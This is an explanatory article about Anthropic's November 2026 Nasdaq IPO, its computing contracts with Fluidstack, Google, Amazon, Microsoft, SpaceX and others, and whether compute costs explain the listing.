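# Did Anthropic go public to pay for computing power? Its data-center spending and the 2026 IPO

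## The March 2026 reports and the listing that followed

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence company, founded in San Francisco in 2021, that develops the Claude family of AI models. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq stock exchange on 19 November 2026 after an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. The offering raised $93.5 billion, more than any previous IPO. Anthropic also buys computing power under contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, and commentators disagree about how much these costs explain the listing. Some think the company went public because it needed money to pay them. Others think it already had enough money and listed for different reasons. Still others think it listed mainly to pass the risk of ordering too much computing power on to public shareholders.

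Talk of a 2026 listing became concrete on Thursday 26 March. *Anthropic Discusses Going Public as Soon as the Fourth Quarter* (2026), by Valida Pau and Sri Muppidi in The Information, reported that Anthropic executives had discussed an IPO as soon as the last quarter of the year, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. Bloomberg followed that evening, New York time, with *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026), published by Bloomberg Law. Its unnamed sources gave October as the earliest date and described first conversations with Wall Street banks. They expected Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Morgan Stanley to compete for the main roles.

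The estimate of more than $60 billion came from bankers competing to run the sale, according to some of The Information's sources. These bankers have reason to estimate high, since their fees grow with the offering. Pau and Muppidi added that the figure would not be set until just before the sale. They also cautioned, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Considers Fourth-Quarter IPO* (2026), that Anthropic might decide not to go public.

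The unnamed people discussed a date, some banks and an amount. Journalists made the link to data centers by mentioning the plan alongside Anthropic's $50 billion data-center program and its deals with Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia. Bloomberg's opening sentence described the plan as part of a race to the stock market with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

The journalists' link was a reasonable guess. When Anthropic raised $30 billion from private investors in February, it listed infrastructure among the uses of the money, along with research and product development. By August, some of Bloomberg's sources were making a similar connection. In *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX's record IPO size or top it* (2026), published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, they described Anthropic and its rivals as grappling with the very high cost of building more advanced AI systems. This comes closer to a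 motive, but it concerns the whole industry's costs and doesn't establish how Anthropic meant to use the proceeds.

In December 2025 the Financial Times had already reported that Anthropic had hired a law firm to prepare for a possible listing in 2026, and Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) brought the report to a wider audience. Fortune (2025) named the firm as Wilson Sonsini and wrote that an IPO would give Anthropic a "vast new war chest of cash". Anthropic denied at the time that it had made any such plans.

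### Why an AI company needs so much computing power

People in the industry call computing power "compute", a term that covers specialized chips, the data centers that house them and the electricity that runs both. Companies describe large sites by how many gigawatts of power they draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

Anthropic is a frontier lab, meaning it builds AI models that are among the most capable of their time. It uses compute for training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months to build a model from data, adjusting the billions of numbers inside it until its output improves. Inference is running the finished model for users. Every answer Claude gives takes a new round of calculation, and long tasks, such as writing and testing software, take many.

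Training and inference strain a company's finances in different ways. A lab pays to train a model before the model has earned anything and without knowing how well it will sell. Inference costs rise with the number of customers and how much they use the model, so they come with revenue, provided the lab has the capacity to serve those customers. Many chips can do either job, so a lab that runs short has to choose between serving today's users and building the next model. Because data centers take a long time to build, it also has to order capacity well before it knows what demand will be. Fast growth brings in more revenue, but it also means the next order has to be even bigger.

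### How an initial public offering works

A private company sells its shares to a limited group of buyers, mostly investment funds, large institutions and wealthy individuals. A listing opens the sale to nearly everyone. According to Fortune (2026), this lets the company reach the widest possible range of investors and makes it easier for early backers and employees to turn their stakes into cash.

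To go public in the United States, a company first submits a registration statement on Form S-1 to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The main part is the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts, obligations and risks to prospective buyers. The company may submit a first draft confidentially and revise it after SEC staff comment, but it must publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Amended versions are labeled S-1/A. Underwriting banks then collect orders from investors within a provisional price range. The day before trading starts, the company and the banks set a single price. Buyers pay and receive their shares shortly afterwards, at the closing.

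An IPO can raise money for chips or data centers only through the sale of primary shares, which are new shares that the company issues. Secondary shares already belong to someone, such as a founder, an employee or an early investor, and that person keeps the money from the sale.

Underwriters also usually receive an overallotment option, which lets them buy extra shares from the company at the offer price. They sell investors more shares than the basic offering contains, typically about 15 percent more. If the price rises once trading starts, they use the option to supply the extra shares. If it falls, they can buy those shares for less in the market, which supports the price but raises no money for the company.

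### From confidential filing to closing

Anthropic confidentially submitted its draft S-1 on 1 June 2026. It said in a public notice that this gave it "the option to go public" after the SEC's review, that the number of shares and the price had not yet been set, and that the offering depended on the market and other factors. A day later, Bloomberg reported that the company had chosen Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead the sale, with JPMorgan also taking part, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic picks Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its IPO*. These were the three banks named in the March reports.

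The timetable then slipped. In August, Bloomberg's sources thought the prospectus might appear by the end of the month. The Information's sources expected it after Labor Day, in early September, with a listing in late September or early October, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. Anthropic did not publish its S-1 until 26 October, and it filed amended versions on 2, 10 and 17 November.

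On 18 November the company set the price at $83 a share. Trading opened on Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT, and the sale closed on 20 November. The listing came later than the October date in Bloomberg's March story, but within the fourth quarter that The Information had named.

### How much the sale brought in

The final amount was much larger than Anthropic's opening terms implied. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the company first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. That would have raised between $57.8 billion and $64.4 billion, almost exactly what the bankers had predicted in March. Anthropic then increased the offering to 980 million shares and priced them above the range. It also gave the underwriters a 30-day option to buy another 147 million new shares, according to its pricing notice (Anthropic, 2026), and they had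 taken all of them by the closing.

Alongside the public offering, seven chip and cloud companies bought $26.0 billion of a separate class of non-voting stock at the same price in a private placement, a sale to chosen investors. The share counts below come from the company's pricing and closing notices. The dollar amounts are those counts multiplied by $83, before the banks' fees and other costs.

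| Part of the sale | Shares | Amount | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shares, basic offering | 956,351,354 | $79.4 billion | Anthropic |
| New shares, underwriters' option | 147,000,000 | $12.2 billion | Anthropic |
| Existing holders' shares | 23,648,646 | $2.0 billion | The holders |
| Private placement | 313,253,007 | $26.0 billion | Anthropic |

Anthropic (2026) put the public offering at $93.5 billion in its closing notice, of which $91.6 billion went to the company, and the whole transaction at $119.5 billion. Anthropic's share of the whole transaction was about $117.6 billion. Press accounts give several other figures, most of them correct for some part of the sale. The $79.4 billion in Oreskovic's article counts only the new shares in the basic offering. The $81.3 billion in CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) also includes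 the existing holders' shares. Both figures date from before the underwriters used their option.

The public offering was more than 50 percent larger than the $60 billion reported in March, and Anthropic's total receipts were nearly double that figure. The company's valuation had risen even faster, from $380 billion in the February funding round to $1.5 trillion at the offer price. The new shares came to a little under 8 percent of the company, whereas raising $60 billion at the February price would have meant selling about a seventh. The bankers presumably had a higher price than February's in mind, but it is clear enough that Anthropic raised more money by selling a smaller share of the company.

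The headline amount is therefore weak evidence of how much money the company needed. The public offering grew by about $30 billion between the first terms and the closing, and the pricing and closing notices don't link the increase to any new expense. Investors wanted more shares at a higher price, and Anthropic sold them. A company might well do that because it expects very large costs, or simply because it sees a good time to sell.

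SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had set the previous IPO record in June. It raised $75 billion at first and $86.2 billion after its underwriters used their option to buy more shares. Anthropic's public offering was about 8 percent larger, with or without the shares from the underwriters' option. SpaceX had the higher valuation at listing, $1.77 trillion. Its existing shareholders sold nothing in the IPO, whereas Anthropic had been considering since the summer whether to let its own shareholders sell.

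In the end, existing holders did sell shares in the public offering, supplying about 2 percent of the total. It would be hard to argue from this that the offering was a way for insiders to cash out. But the listing also gives employees and early investors a market where they can sell once the agreements that temporarily bar them from selling expire.

### The share price since

*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day of Anthropic's debut because investors were worried about the outlook for AI. The stock nevertheless opened at $111.50, reached $114.99 and closed at just over $97. Anthropic would have raised roughly $15 billion more if it had sold its new shares in the public offering at that closing price.

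Three trading days later, the offer price looked favorable to the company instead. On 24 November the shares fell as low as $75.61 before closing at $81.91, according to *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026). The underwriters had already used their option by then. If they had waited, they could have bought some of the extra shares in the market for less than $83, and Anthropic would not have received part of the $12.2 billion.

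The stock recovered just as quickly. On 30 November it rose about 16 percent to $106.45, its first close above $100, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 3 December it reached $122.14 during trading, which valued the company at nearly $2.2 trillion, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026). These swings didn't change the amount Anthropic had received, since buyers on an exchange pay the previous owner of the shares. They matter to the company if it wants to sell more stock, because at $122 it would have to issue about a third fewer shares than at $83 to raise the same sum.

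## The computing deals, supplier by supplier

Anthropic never had to find the $50 billion for its data-center program up front. Other companies borrowed roughly that much, and Anthropic pays rent for what they build and buy. The March reports mentioned the program alongside Anthropic's listing plans, and an offering of $60 billion would more than cover it. By November, three of Anthropic's contracts with individual suppliers were each larger than the program, and all three took their present form after the March reports.

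### The $50 billion plan with Fluidstack

On 12 November 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a "$50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure" with Fluidstack, a company that develops and runs data centers for AI developers. The first sites, in Texas and New York, would begin operating during 2026, and more sites would follow. Fluidstack (2025) gave the same $50 billion figure, but neither company divided it between buildings and chips or explained who would put up the money.

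Reporters understandably took the $50 billion to be Anthropic's own spending. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) described a spending plan by Anthropic, and the first large build-out the company had taken on directly instead of through cloud companies. The only hint that the money might not be Anthropic's own came at the end of its announcement, where the company promised "cost-effective, capital-efficient approaches" to growth.

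Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, later worked out who was paying for what. Its *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies five sites. The capacities below count only the power available to the computers, excluding cooling and other overheads.

| Site | Developer | Capacity | Debt raised for the buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.20 billion |
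| Barber Lake, Texas | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.73 billion |
| Abernathy, Texas | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.30 billion |
| River Bend, Louisiana | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack joint venture | 430 MW | $5.70 billion |
| Total | | 1,428 MW | $15.18 billion |

The arrangement is much the same at each site. A developer supplies land, permits and a large power connection. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 control sites with so much electricity because they began as bitcoin miners. A company set up for the project borrows from institutional investors, then builds and owns the data center. Fluidstack leases the finished space and starts paying rent as each part is delivered. Anthropic pays Fluidstack for the space and for installing and running the equipment.

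Anthropic leases the chips at Fluidstack's sites for five years from a separate company, AI XPV Platform, which borrows money to buy racks of Google-designed chips. AI XPV Platform is the equipment company of a financing venture that the chip company Broadcom announced in June 2026 with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone (Broadcom, 2026). The venture's first transaction was worth $35 billion and covered more than one gigawatt of equipment for Anthropic. Lenders release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expected them to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

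The loans for the buildings and the $34.5 billion that lenders committed for the chips total about $49.7 billion. That is close to the announced $50 billion, although Anthropic has never confirmed that its figure refers to these loans. Epoch AI's *Anthropic Lake Mariner* (2026) estimates the cost of the completed New York site, including chips, at $14.3 billion. If the other four sites cost as much per megawatt, all five would cost about $54 billion. The $50 billion was most likely the approximate cost of the whole project, whoever paid for it.

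Anthropic's own accounts show that it paid little of the cost up front. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment of every kind in the first half of 2026. That is less than 1 percent of $50 billion. Anthropic pays the cost later, as rent. If the leases run to full term, the rent has to repay the loans with interest and leave the landlords a profit, so Anthropic may end up paying more than $50 billion in total. But it can pay out of several years' revenue, and the payments begin only when there is capacity to use.

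This was hard to see in March. Investors had already lent money for some of the buildings, but Broadcom did not announce the chip financing until June.

Fluidstack was an unusual choice for Anthropic, which already rented from the largest cloud providers. Capacity's *Inside the $35bn deal* (2026) attributes the choice to reliable delivery and custom design, not price. Anthropic had praised Fluidstack's speed in supplying gigawatts of power.

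Only a small part of the capacity is running so far. Epoch AI judged from satellite and drone images that the first of the project's three buildings at Lake Mariner, a former coal plant site on Lake Ontario, was operating by the end of May, with 42 megawatts. In late July the second building was mostly complete, and workers were still installing coolers on the roof of the third. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) raised the figure for the site to 210 megawatts on 31 October. The figure and the date exactly match the group's August projection, so the entry may repeat that forecast rather than report a new observation. TeraWulf aimed to power up the third building before the end of 2026, but Epoch AI did not expect it to be fully running until March 2027.

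There is less evidence from the other sites. Abernathy was due for delivery in the second half of 2026. NewsBTC's *Cipher Digital Starts Booking HPC Lease Revenue as $9.1B Contract Takes Shape* (2026) reports that Cipher recorded its first revenue from leasing high-performance computing space in the third quarter and extended the Barber Lake lease to 20 years. Hut 8 (2026) was still describing its contracted projects as advancing toward delivery in early November. *What TeraWulf (WULF) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Griffin, 2026) puts TeraWulf's quarterly lease revenue at $63 million, nearly twice the previous quarter's. That figure covers all of the company's tenants and is far smaller than the sums in Anthropic's other contracts.

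### Google and Broadcom

Google designs its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), and Broadcom helps develop and supply them. Anthropic rents TPUs through Google's cloud service and also leases the hardware for use in other companies' buildings. The machines at the Fluidstack sites are leased, so Anthropic's deals with Google partly overlap with the $50 billion plan.

Before the March reports, the main public figure was vague. TradeInformer's *Apollo leads $35 billion Broadcom AI financing tied to Anthropic expansion* reports that in October 2025 Anthropic outlined an expansion of its TPU use worth "tens of billions of dollars", which would bring well over a gigawatt online in 2026. In April 2026 the companies announced another expansion, which The Energy Mag's *Nexus Seeks $15B for Anthropic Texas AI Data Center With Google Backstop* puts at "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation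 capacity.

Anthropic's IPO filing disclosed an amount for its cloud contract with Google. The companies signed the contract in March, the same month that news of the possible IPO came out, and kept amending it through October. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) found a minimum of about $114.5 billion through July 2033 in the first public version of the filing. A week later, the minimum had risen to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), which used the filing's 2 November amendment. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) gave the same amount from the 10 November amendment. That averages about $16.5 billion a year over the contract. Because the companies amended the contract repeatedly, it is impossible to tell how much of this Anthropic had agreed to in March.

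Anthropic has also agreed to buy more TPU capacity from Google and other providers, for delivery between 2028 and 2031. It estimates the cost at $125 billion to $150 billion, depending on prices, how much capacity arrives and how the providers deploy it. It does not include this estimate in its table of contractual obligations.

An earlier press report put the Google Cloud commitment at $200 billion over five years. Zinner declined to treat the filing as a correction, because the two figures may not cover the same agreements. The hardware prices can't be checked either. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) found that Anthropic blacked out the prices of the chip units in the contracts it published, which include an equipment lease with Broadcom.

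### Amazon

Amazon supplies Trainium chips, which it designs itself. In late 2025 the most visible part of the relationship was Project Rainier, an Amazon campus in Indiana that serves Anthropic. Introl's *Anthropic's $50B Infrastructure Pivot*, a post on a data-center contractor's blog, describes seven buildings with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips and about 500 megawatts of power. By October 2026 Epoch AI's estimate for the campus, which it lists as New Carlisle, had reached 1,037 megawatts, with a capital cost of $39.3 billion. The estimated power is roughly five times that of Lake Mariner at the end of that month.

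The long-term contract with Amazon came a few weeks after the IPO reports. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in April to spend more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. The filing gives a similar figure, a minimum of $110.0 billion from May 2026 to April 2036, or about $11 billion a year on average. The minimum stayed the same when Anthropic amended the filing in November.

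Anthropic has agreed to spend at least $110 billion, and Amazon may supply up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Dividing the first figure by the second doesn't give a reliable price per gigawatt to compare with other deals, because Anthropic may well spend more than the minimum if Amazon delivers all 5 gigawatts.

### Microsoft and Nvidia

Nvidia makes the most widely used AI chips, called graphics processing units or GPUs. In the Microsoft deal, Nvidia supplies the chips and Microsoft rents the computing capacity to Anthropic through its cloud service, Azure. The three companies announced the deal in November 2025, within days of the Fluidstack plan. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of Azure capacity and could contract for more, up to one gigawatt. In March, the $30 billion was the most precise public figure for any of Anthropic's cloud contracts.

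In the filing, Anthropic's minimum is $44.9 billion, about 50% more than the announced figure. The contract period runs from November 2026 to mid-2033, ending in May according to Zinner and June according to Sean. Spread evenly, the minimum would be about $6.7 billion a year, the smallest of the three cloud minimums. The period began in the same month as the listing, a year after the announcement, so the contract had hardly started to cost Anthropic anything when it sold its shares.

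Microsoft delivers the capacity in blocks, and some may arrive late. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in late October that some GPU capacity it rents from other companies was behind schedule. It did not say which customers were waiting for that capacity. These supply chains have become so long that a cloud company may itself be renting the machines it rents out.

### SpaceX

Anthropic had no computing deals with SpaceX in March 2026. Between May and October, it signed a series of agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, SpaceXAI, for computing capacity that runs on Nvidia GPUs. Anthropic could spend up to $120.5 billion on this capacity through 2029, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

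One agreement gave Anthropic the full capacity of Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Capacity. The online directory TensorFeed lists the SpaceXAI Colossus site in Memphis at 300 megawatts, but the agreements must cover a good deal more than that. Once SpaceXAI has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. That annual bill is more than twice Epoch AI's estimate of the entire capital cost of Lake Mariner, which will be somewhat larger than the Memphis site.

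If Anthropic paid SpaceX the full rate and spent only the minimum with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, SpaceX would receive more each year than the other three combined. Sean's averages for those three add up to about $34 billion a year. Anthropic has bought a great deal of capacity from SpaceX that it can use quickly, at a very high monthly price. But the $120.5 billion is a maximum, and either side can cancel the agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

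### AMD and the smaller suppliers

Much less is known about AMD, Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs. Anthropic's prospectus lists AMD's chips as one of the four families it uses to run its models, along with Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Forlini and Global Data Center Hub both repeat the list without giving the size or dates of any AMD contract. AMD mainly sells chips and has no large cloud business, so Anthropic could be using AMD's chips through another supplier.

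Software written for one kind of chip usually needs a lot of work before it runs well on another. Anthropic can use four kinds, and says it spent years building a system that assigns each job to suitable hardware across its cloud providers. This lowers its costs and makes it less dependent on any one supplier.

Anthropic's prospectus does not name some of its other commitments. Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's filing with those of its partners and found that Akamai, an internet infrastructure company the prospectus does not mention, had disclosed a seven-year contract worth about $11.6 billion. It also found ties with Nscale and CoreWeave, two cloud companies that specialize in AI.

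### Anthropic Direct

Through a program it calls Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases chips and data-center space itself instead of buying finished capacity from a cloud provider. Its partners secure the land and electricity, then build and run the data centers. Anthropic decides which equipment goes where. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years, excluding interest.

Most of that figure is probably payments for equipment. Broadcom's equipment leases to Anthropic run for five years, according to Global Data Center Hub, while some of the power and building contracts run for 20. Forlini dates the agreements from around 30 September 2026, but the first facility of this kind opened earlier that year. Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operating services. The $50 billion plan looks very much like the program's first stage.

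In ordinary cloud rental, one supplier owns the chips and the building, buys the electricity and keeps everything working. The customer pays a single price that includes the supplier's profit, and construction delays are mainly the supplier's problem. Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic has to coordinate all of this itself, and a delay may leave it with chips it has nowhere to install or rent to pay on a building without chips.

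If Anthropic owned its data centers, it would have to pay for construction and hardware before it could use them, but it would keep whatever they were worth afterwards. As a tenant, it avoids that upfront cost, and the chips' resale value after five years mainly affects their owners and the owners' lenders. But it can pay rent for years without ending up with an asset it could sell or borrow against.

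Anthropic gives several reasons for the change, including speed. The company wrote in its prospectus that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment" and had underestimated its needs. Anthropic Direct lets it reserve buildings early and commit to chips later, when it has a better idea of demand and of which hardware is best. Chips cost far more than the buildings, so this delays the larger spending decision. TeraWulf's debt for the Lake Mariner buildings is less than a quarter of the estimated cost of the finished site, according to Epoch AI's figures.

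Another reason is that Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell competing AI products. Anthropic warned investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short and could learn about its business from what it orders. Anthropic also expects "long-term economic advantages" from the program, presumably because it would no longer pay a cloud company's profit margin on everything it uses.

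Data Center Frontier's *TeraWulf's $19B Anthropic Lease Puts Its Brownfield AI Strategy to the Test* describes Anthropic's 20-year lease, worth about $19 billion, for 401 megawatts at a former aluminum smelter in Hawesville, Kentucky. Anthropic leases directly from TeraWulf rather than through Fluidstack. TeraWulf has to finance and build the campus, and Anthropic starts paying rent as each part is ready, beginning in the second half of 2027. TeraWulf expects to deliver the rest by early 2028.

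The other project is in Hubbard, Texas, where Nexus Data Centers is developing a 2,900-acre campus. Octus' *Anthropic-Linked Nexus Data Centers Lining Up Roughly $15B in Bridge Financing* reports that Nexus, not Anthropic, was seeking a short-term loan of about $15 billion. A press report in March had already linked Anthropic to the campus, with a first phase of about 500 megawatts that could eventually grow to 7.7 gigawatts. The site will have its own gas-fired power plant. The Next Web (2026) noted that Anthropic gets a large new campus in Hubbard without building it, which is also true of the Fluidstack sites.

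The program makes Anthropic less reliant on Google as a landlord, but Anthropic still needs Google's chips and financial backing. Google designed the TPUs that Anthropic leases for the Fluidstack sites, and it has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent. It has also guaranteed Anthropic's leases in Kentucky (Moadel, 2026, *TeraWulf Falls 4% Despite Google Backstop for $19 Billion Anthropic Leases*).

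Anthropic also takes on costs that a cloud company would normally pay and include in its price. Some of the 20-year contracts pass on fuel costs without a cap, and Anthropic has guaranteed up to $500 million of one data-center provider's power purchases. It has also promised to cover increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers. These obligations could easily outlast several generations of chips. Anthropic expects more of its computing investment to be capital expenditure and leases, so the $482 million it spent on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 is a poor guide to spending in later years.

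### March and November compared

In March, bankers were already talking about raising more than $60 billion, before Anthropic had signed the Amazon contract or any of the SpaceX agreements. Anthropic signed the first version of the Google contract that same month, and its executives may have known what they were negotiating. But the estimate predates most of the commitments that could now be cited as the reason for it.

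The rows below overlap, particularly for TPUs, and they mix minimums with ceilings and estimates, so they don't add up to a meaningful total.

| Supplier or program | Chips | Known in March 2026 | Known in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidstack plan | Google TPUs | $50 billion, with no breakdown | Five sites with 1.4 gigawatts; about $49.7 billion of debt, owed by other companies |
| Google, with Broadcom | Google TPUs | "Tens of billions of dollars"; well over 1 gigawatt in 2026 | At least $121.3 billion, April 2026 to July 2033; another $125–150 billion estimated for TPU capacity from Google and others, 2028 to 2031 |
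| Amazon | Trainium | Project Rainier, about 500 megawatts in late 2025 | At least $110.0 billion, May 2026 to April 2036; up to 5 gigawatts |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | $30 billion, with an option for more, up to 1 gigawatt | At least $44.9 billion, November 2026 to mid-2033 |
| SpaceX | Nvidia GPUs | No agreement yet | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | No contract size reported | Chips in use; no contract size reported |
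| Anthropic Direct | Leased hardware, including TPUs | Known only through the Fluidstack plan | About $125.2 billion of rent over five years, excluding interest |

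## The view that Anthropic listed to pay for computing power

Anthropic could have listed to pay for compute even if it wasn't short of money in November 2026. People who hold this view are mostly thinking of the years ahead. They expect a company that builds frontier models to need far more compute every few years, and they think only the stock market can keep supplying money on that scale. Revell (2026), in *Anthropic files SEC paperwork as AI giant prepares for major IPO*, wrote on the day the prospectus came out that Anthropic was heading for Nasdaq "as it seeks capital for the AI buildout". Two days later Parekh (2026), in *AI*, described Anthropic's balance sheet, which showed $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, as "built for the bills ahead".

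### What Anthropic's leaders said

Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, came closest to stating a motive on 4 June 2026, three days after the company submitted its draft filing. In an interview with Bloomberg's Shirin Ghaffary at the Bloomberg Tech conference in San Francisco, she called training AI models "a very capital-intensive business", with a big upfront cost both to train the models and to run them for users. Her "guess" was that the core group of companies at the frontier "are just going to need access to capital", and she added, "I think the public market is very well suited to that." CEOInterviews' *Daniela Amodei on AI capital requirements* places the passage about six minutes into Bloomberg's video.

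PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* presented this as an explanation of why companies like Anthropic go public. Amodei's own claim was weaker. She was guessing about a group of companies, and she said that the public market suited their needs without ruling out other ways of meeting them. She may have hedged for legal reasons, since US securities law restricts what executives can say to promote a share sale while the SEC is reviewing it. She also declined to comment when asked whether Anthropic was racing to list first. Even so, Anthropic's president brought up the cost of compute and the merits of the public market together just after the company filed to go public, which is fairly direct evidence of how its leaders were thinking.

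Anthropic gave no reason for listing in its June notice, although the SEC rule it used allows companies to state an offering's purpose briefly. Chief executive Dario Amodei, Daniela's brother, spoke before ringing the opening bell in November, and the remarks quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) were about AI safety. Bloomberg's sources, in the August report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, did not call the high cost of advanced models a reason to list either.

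The company was more open about its private fundraising. On 28 May it announced that it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, and said the money would help "expand compute to meet growing demand for Claude", along with safety research and new products. The version of the announcement published by GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, lists the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix among the investors. Anthropic expected its ties with them to "help us scale our compute reliably". It submitted the draft prospectus four days later, and probably wanted the next, larger sum at least partly for compute too.

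### From compute to the stock market

The full argument has five steps:

1. Better models need more compute.
2. A lab has to order this compute years before it earns anything from it.
3. Suppliers, and the lenders behind them, want proof that the lab can pay.
4. The sums become too large for occasional private funding rounds.
5. The lab therefore needs lasting access to the largest pool of capital it can find, which means going public.

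Anthropic described its need for compute in the risk factors of its prospectus. In passages quoted by Forlini, it told investors that its models depend on access to "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", and that it competes for this compute with "some of the world's largest and most well-capitalized technology companies". Risk factors are partly a legal precaution, because companies list nearly everything that could go wrong so that investors can't later say they weren't warned. But compute is also Anthropic's largest operating expense. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, also named compute and energy as the company's biggest hurdles.

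Anthropic also discussed compute when it presented the shares to investors. The roadshow video on its IPO website has eleven chapters, including "Approach to compute" and "Financial model". Anthropic would have needed those chapters whatever its reason for listing, because investors could not value the shares without some idea of what compute costs.

Good evidence also supports the long wait between order and revenue. Data centers take a year or two to build and reserve, and Anthropic has already agreed to buy capacity for delivery as late as 2031. But Anthropic mostly pays for capacity when it arrives rather than when it places the order. About $70 billion of its roughly $895 billion in commitments falls due in the twelve months after the listing, according to the analyst Nick Patience.

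The evidence that suppliers want proof Anthropic can pay is more indirect. Rijo found in the contracts published with the prospectus that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Google has also guaranteed Anthropic's leases in Kentucky, which suggests that the landlord or its lenders wanted a financially stronger company to guarantee the rent. Some smaller cloud companies that serve Anthropic have yet to raise the money to build. Patience notes that Anthropic's commitments with Nscale, worth up to $44.6 billion, depend on financing that Nscale still has to find.

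A listing could reassure Anthropic's suppliers and lenders. It puts more shareholders' money behind the company's commitments, and shareholders take losses before lenders do. It also requires Anthropic to publish quarterly accounts, so a bank considering a loan for a new data center can check whether the future tenant is earning enough to pay its rent. This inference is sensible, but no public record shows a supplier or lender asking Anthropic to go public or making a contract depend on it.

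The claim that Anthropic needed more money than private rounds could supply is also an inference, and the $65 billion the company raised privately in May is evidence against it. Defenders of the claim have to argue that Anthropic could not rely on raising that much privately again whenever it needed to.

Supporters of this view can point to Alphabet, Google's parent company, as an example of how much a listed company can raise. On 1 June, the day Anthropic submitted its draft filing, Alphabet announced that it would sell $80 billion of equity to expand its AI infrastructure. Two days later it increased the amount to $84.75 billion, more than the $81.3 billion that Anthropic's public offering raised before the underwriters used their option. Alphabet already expected capital spending of $180 billion to $190 billion for the year. A company competing with Alphabet for the same chips and electricity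 might well want to be able to raise money the same way.

Anthropic's share structure would make it easy to return to investors in this way. According to the cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. That percentage stays the same however many ordinary shares Anthropic issues, so it can sell new stock repeatedly without the founders losing their majority. But founders who only wanted to stay in charge would have designed the structure the same way.

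### Ordering too much or too little

Before the reports of an IPO in March, Dario Amodei had already described how hard it was to order compute. At the New York Times DealBook Summit in December 2025, he said the industry faced a "real dilemma" because data centers can take several years to set up and nobody knows how quickly the economic value of AI will grow in the meantime. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Says Some Tech Firms Too Risky With AI Spending* (2025) reports that he also suggested some companies were taking on too much risk by committing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

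Amodei gave figures for the problem in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). As Fortune (2026) recounted it, Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold each year and stood at around $10 billion. Two more years at that pace would take it to $1 trillion, and Anthropic would have to order a similar amount of compute well in advance to meet that demand. But if revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt".

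A small slowdown would be enough to produce that result. Revenue that grows tenfold twice rises from $10 billion to $1 trillion. If it grows ninefold twice, it reaches $810 billion, which leaves the company $190 billion short of its compute bill, before salaries. At fivefold growth, still extraordinary for a company of this size, revenue would be $250 billion and the gap $750 billion. Amodei concluded that he couldn't buy $1 trillion a year of compute for 2027, though part of him wondered whether the tenfold growth would continue.

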